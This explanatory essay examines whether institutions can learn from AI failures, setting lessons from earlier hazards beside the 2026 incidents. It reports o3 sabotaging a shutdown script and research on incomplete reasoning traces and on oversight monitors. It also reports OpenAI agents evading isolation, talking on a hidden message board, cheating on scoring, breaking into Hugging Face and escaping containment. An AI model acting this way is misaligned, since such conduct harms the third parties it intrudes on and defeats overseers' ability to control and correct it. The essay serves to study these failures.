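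OpenAI traced the flattery to several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In other cases investigators have less evidence. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers found that this record is often incomplete. The researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Investigators would struggle to explain a failure from a record with such gaps.

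OpenAI had the time and means to correct GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and could do so because the model ran on computers it controlled. By contrast, DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to download in January 2025, so no company or government could recall every copy. A system might also resist being shut down. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made the priority clearer, which suggests confusion rather than a wish to survive. But Palisade still saw some models resist in later versions of the test.

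The next system will resemble the last in many ways, but the gap between a system and its overseers may grow. Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025) tried to measure how such a gap affects oversight, using four games in which a weaker AI system had to oversee a stronger one. They rated both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage would score about ten points in eleven games. At that gap, the overseer succeeded in about 52 percent of debates, but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in computer code. These were only games, and a real developer could make the steps between systems smaller, but the results are still evidence that a method that works between near-equals can fail when one side is much stronger.

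Human extinction would kill the executives of AI companies along with everyone else, so in one sense they bear the risk more fully than the early factory owners did. But in September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent, and his company went on building it. A company that stops gives up all its profits but removes only part of the danger, because its rivals continue. For smaller harms, the law is beginning to shift the burden to developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. No court could collect a fine after human extinction, and even for smaller harms, $1 million is little to a company with revenues in the billions.

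### What governments could copy from nuclear control

Nuclear weapons were governable partly because they need scarce materials. The rough equivalent for AI is specialised chips. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of them, and very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so governments could in principle track them as they track enriched uranium. Smugglers are already trying to evade controls on these chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The resemblance also ends once a model is trained, because a thief could copy the model without limit, while stolen enriched uranium is enough for only one bomb or a few.

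Detection from a distance is weaker still, because training a dangerous model looks like any other work in a large data centre from the outside. Satellites can find the building and measure its cooling, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn what its chips were computing.

No event has shown what AI can do the way Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons can do, and researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster. Fear of retaliation also works differently with AI, because a government that builds a powerful system may expect to control it and gain a lead. If the government were wrong, the threat would come from the system itself, and leaders could not defuse it by calling another government.

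### Whether safety work makes the fall higher

If small failures teach people useful lessons, preventing them may do harm. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. Chalk would improve her grip and help her climb higher, but she would then fall from a height that might kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

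Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will occur, meaning one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle whose conclusion is hard to believe, and ask critics to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't help the danger grow.

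Failure might not be certain if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets steadily harder to achieve, and that danger will sometimes outgrow safety even if safety usually keeps up. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a failure certain. If the risk on each try falls fast enough, the total risk may never reach certainty, as the arithmetic of successive tries showed.

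The argument is weaker where it infers that a worse first failure means a worse outcome overall. Suppose an AI accident will kill 10,000 people this year unless a safety measure prevents it, and another will kill a million in ten years whatever anyone does now. With the measure, the first failure is a hundred times worse, but 10,000 fewer people die. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and agree that saving the village would be right. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that an early one might make them less likely.

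That reply depends on people learning from the early disaster or taking fright. A fall from four feet ends the climber's climb, but an AI accident ends development only if people choose to stop. Cappelen and colleagues also tell critics who put their hopes in learning that people will probably learn too slowly. If they are right, allowing the early accident protects nobody from the later one. The argument against safety measures is therefore strong only if survivable failures prepare people for fatal ones.

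Once a climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. For the same reason, according to a footnote, the argument also mostly does not apply to safety work on a system already able to kill everyone, though the philosophers note that an AI system might do things worse than extinction. The argument is strongest against measures that make today's systems seem safe and so attract money for more powerful ones.

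### Accidents that lead to a ban

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses the value of accidents more directly. It describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. An accident that raised the chance of a ban from 50 to 75 percent would halve the chance of destruction.

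In one hypothetical case, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research in time.

Comparing expected deaths gives no reason to let a city die in the hope of a ban. Suppose the city has 100,000 people and the later system has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion. Losing the city would reduce expected deaths if it raised the chance of an effective, lasting ban by more than 1 in 8,000. But nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even know its direction. A government might respond to the disaster by racing to build military AI, or developers might fix the immediate fault and announce that they had solved the problem. Either response could raise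 the later risk by more than 1 in 8,000.

Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that any accident that occurs leads to a ban on dangerous research. An accident is more likely to have that effect if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if no simple adjustment could have prevented it. Large accidents are also less likely, so the most persuasive ones may never happen. They allow that a near-accident might be enough, which is the most useful part of their proposal, since people can publicise a close call without anyone having to die.

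They also suggest that this approach may favour making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing systems in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. Relying on liability is a poor choice for the most powerful systems. It can influence a company that expects to survive its mistake, but nobody would be left to collect damages after an irretrievable failure.

The philosophers' historical examples of accidents ending a technology are mixed. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 helped to end passenger airships, but aeroplanes were already replacing them, so people gave up little. They write that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear plant from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island. But two new reactors started running beside older ones in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and other countries kept building them throughout. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and no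 country has banned them. Accidents more often lead to rules about how to use a technology than to its abandonment. The philosophers also admit that none of their successful cases has lasted close to the thousands of years that a ban on dangerous AI might need to last.

### Which lessons are likely to carry over

The table applies lessons from the earlier histories to AI systems capable of a takeover. The judgements are about how well each lesson would still hold once a system can take over.

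| Lesson from survivable hazards | Likely to carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let people report mistakes and close calls without punishment | Likely | It depends on how organisations treat their staff, not on the technology |
| Make those who want to go ahead show that it is safe | Likely | NASA's managers reversed this burden before both shuttle losses, and the same pressures exist in AI companies |
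| Give outside reviewers the power to stop a project | Likely | Critics of the colliders and the lunar quarantine lacked it, and it would work for any project that people can still stop |
| Check one warning system against another | Doubtful | It works if the systems fail independently, but AI systems with similar training may share faults or cooperate |
| Treat a good test record as evidence of safety | Doubtful | The evidence shrinks as systems get better at recognising tests |
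| Control scarce materials | Doubtful | Chips are scarce, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it |
| Expect a disaster to bring lasting restraint | Doubtful | People may fix the immediate fault and carry on, and a large warning may never come |
| Detect forbidden work from a distance | Unlikely | A dangerous training run looks like ordinary computing from outside |
| Rely on fear of retaliation | Unlikely | Builders may expect to stay in control, and the system itself may have nothing to fear |
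| Release first and correct later | Unlikely | A system that had taken over could prevent the correction |
| Take comfort from having survived so far | Unlikely | Systems too weak to take over would have left people alive whatever their motives |

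## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of companies and public bodies without being told to. The break-ins did harm, but nobody died and the victims could repair their systems. The year therefore directly tested the reassuring view that institutions adapt after such failures. AI companies adapted quickly, but largely on terms they set themselves. OpenAI lost control of another model about a month after it announced tighter safeguards.

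### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had begun to get around both restrictions in May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the response did not know that agents had been using it to exchange messages, and the tests resumed.

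By 8 July the agents had a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, and investigators connected the two intrusions the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

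The agents were trying to pass their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would reject those answers. They were wrong, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, supplied an outside account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Some agents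 refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack the computers around them fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This second claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on that case.

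### Late and incomplete disclosure

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | September |
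| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI agents go beyond their instructions on US government websites | Summer | 25 September |
| An OpenAI research model escapes from a training environment | 20 September | 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, but never runs them | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November |

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that nobody found any sign that the agent accessed patient records. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government is more troubling than the damage. OpenAI knew that the agent had accessed non-public files in August, the month it published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, but did not tell the government until September.

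Such delays are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against them. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 percent gave the exact model and version. The list can't include incidents that companies have kept secret, so the typical delay is probably longer. OpenAI disclosed its incident eight days after the break-in ended, but exactly 70 days after 12 May, when an agent left the first message for others.

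The number of known incidents is hard to interpret, because it can rise either when agents misbehave more often or when people start looking for incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has been searching its records since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That search makes the company's record look worse, but it is also one of the better signs that the company is learning.

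### Two pauses and another escape

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for achieving results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release, but the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to both the break-in and early evidence that the coming Astra model might have critically dangerous hacking abilities, so we can't know how long OpenAI would have paused for the break-in alone.

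The new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and staff must halt an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

On 20 September a research model nevertheless escaped from a restricted environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the company seems to have reacted on the day of the escape. In July, eight days passed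 between the start of the break-in and the alert that led to its discovery.

During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, though OpenAI says it found no easy way for them to do this while also evading its monitors. The company repaired the flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

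OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company has announced a general halt. Withholding a model from release would not have prevented the July break-in, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public.

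Anthropic suspended some evaluations and some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, and later delayed a stage of training to strengthen security. In February, before any of these incidents, it had removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its partial pauses show that a company may stop some work without such a pledge. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to restart, and a rival's progress gives it a reason to restart early.

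A short pause after an embarrassing incident is weak evidence of learning. OpenAI would probably have paused whether its managers had changed their minds about the danger or only wanted to calm the public, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The September escape is better evidence. Effective repairs in August should have made an escape less likely, so it counts against those repairs, but not heavily, because OpenAI was still moving much of its work to safer systems.

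### Letting outsiders look

OpenAI limited the first outside investigators to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the early signs in May and the days when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, the periods most useful for judging how well the company had monitored its models. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that lawmakers might have to require it.

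According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would need access to complete records, staff interviews, searches of the training data, and the chance to run the models and reproduce their behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would resemble the water-tank test that explained the Comet crashes, because it could separate the real cause from suspected ones.

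On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Anthropic went further in practice, and in October gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access much like that of its own risk assessors, although customer data and the design of its models stayed off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrow categories of information, but METR can then object publicly. Both companies had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

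OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They set up short pilot projects on agreed topics, and none covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR will study one large training run, although it had asked to investigate internal incidents. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

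OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day training resumed. In The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says the researchers broke rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been on the team working with METR and had complained that METR would get too little access.

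Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. Korbak says they have made colleagues afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, which would matter whoever is right. AI companies need protected reporting like aviation's, because an outside evaluator with a few months' access will often depend on an employee to say where to look.

### What governments did

The strongest government response so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its precautions. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and hand over profits from the risky ones, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that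 every major AI developer has found.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that California is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits or change how it tests models would cost OpenAI far more. But lawsuits usually take years, so a ruling would probably come after OpenAI has finished its next generation of models, which will take months.

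New state laws will also be slow to take effect. California and Illinois have adopted AI laws, but the audits Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. If models keep improving at close to the pace of 2026, the first auditors will examine systems several generations newer than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

The federal government relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though a company that ignored it would break no law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord alongside the company's own earlier pledge, so the accord may have helped turn promises into agreements.

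President Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the United States announced a channel for discussing incidents. These steps came about ten weeks after the break-in, while the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. Like the hotline, the channel leaves each side free to keep building. Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He argued that people who wanted a slowdown were trying to stop an American lead over China.

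### How far the conditions for learning held

The table scores the episode against the five conditions for learning from failure.

| Condition | Did it hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the failure | Partly | Staff saw signs in May, but the security leaders did not learn what they meant until July |
| Investigators can trace the cause | For the break-in, largely | The agents wrote down their plans, but OpenAI is still unsure why an agent wrote the email scripts |
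| People have the time and means to act before the next failure | Partly | OpenAI could stop its own runs, but another model escaped in September |
| The next hazard resembles the last | For similar escapes, yes | The same monitors and barriers apply, but a more capable system may hide its plans |
| Those who can act bear the cost of failure | Partly | OpenAI lost time and faces a lawsuit, but Hugging Face and public agencies also had to deal with intrusions they had not caused |

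Most of what people know about July comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning, a source that may not last. The Wall Street Journal reports that AI company employees this summer discussed designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. The fired researchers had wanted companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also warned of a race towards systems that nobody can monitor.

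Tests may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 3 December, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Investigators could read about the July agents' interest in the scoring program because the agents did not hide it. A system that hid the same interest might pass the tests OpenAI has written since.

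### Prevention failed and response worked late

The break-in tested the first two layers of defence, prevention and response, but not the third, resilience. Prevention failed because the agents got out. Response eventually succeeded when OpenAI stopped the remaining runs, but by then agents had been moving through two companies' systems for more than a week.

As with the nuclear close calls, asking what else would have had to go wrong is more useful than reacting with alarm to OpenAI's phrase "warning shot." To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have needed an aim that reached beyond a test, a place to keep running where OpenAI could not switch them off, and the ability to do serious damage from there. They showed no sign of such an aim. The second condition is less reassuring because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, as the computer scientist Stuart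 Russell stresses in Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. They used it to pursue a score, but the same access would have been just as useful for something worse.

Altman has defended OpenAI's general approach by saying that some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world, so the way to make AI safe is to release it in stages. His colleague Greg Brockman adds that finishing a powerful system in isolation and then switching it on would be more frightening. This is a good point, and it resembles the case for practising at low stakes. But the break-in came from an internal test of models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended to keep that test away from the real world, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in it.

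An optimist can fairly say that AI systems failed visibly while people could still stop them, and that two leading companies gave up time and money in response. Within five months of the break-in, outsiders were working inside one company and had agreements to examine models at another. In older industries, regulators often got that far only after many deaths. The reaction to the September escape was also much faster than the reaction to the one in July.

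A pessimist can answer that OpenAI had the warning it needed in May and did not connect it to the trouble in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. NASA, too, had recorded foam strikes before the Columbia disaster. The pessimist's case is strongest on enforcement, since the companies can still decide when to pause, and OpenAI decides how much its evaluators see. These failures don't show that nobody learned anything, since the first repairs to the Comet also failed and aviation still became safe. However, airlines flew much the same aircraft while they learned, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.
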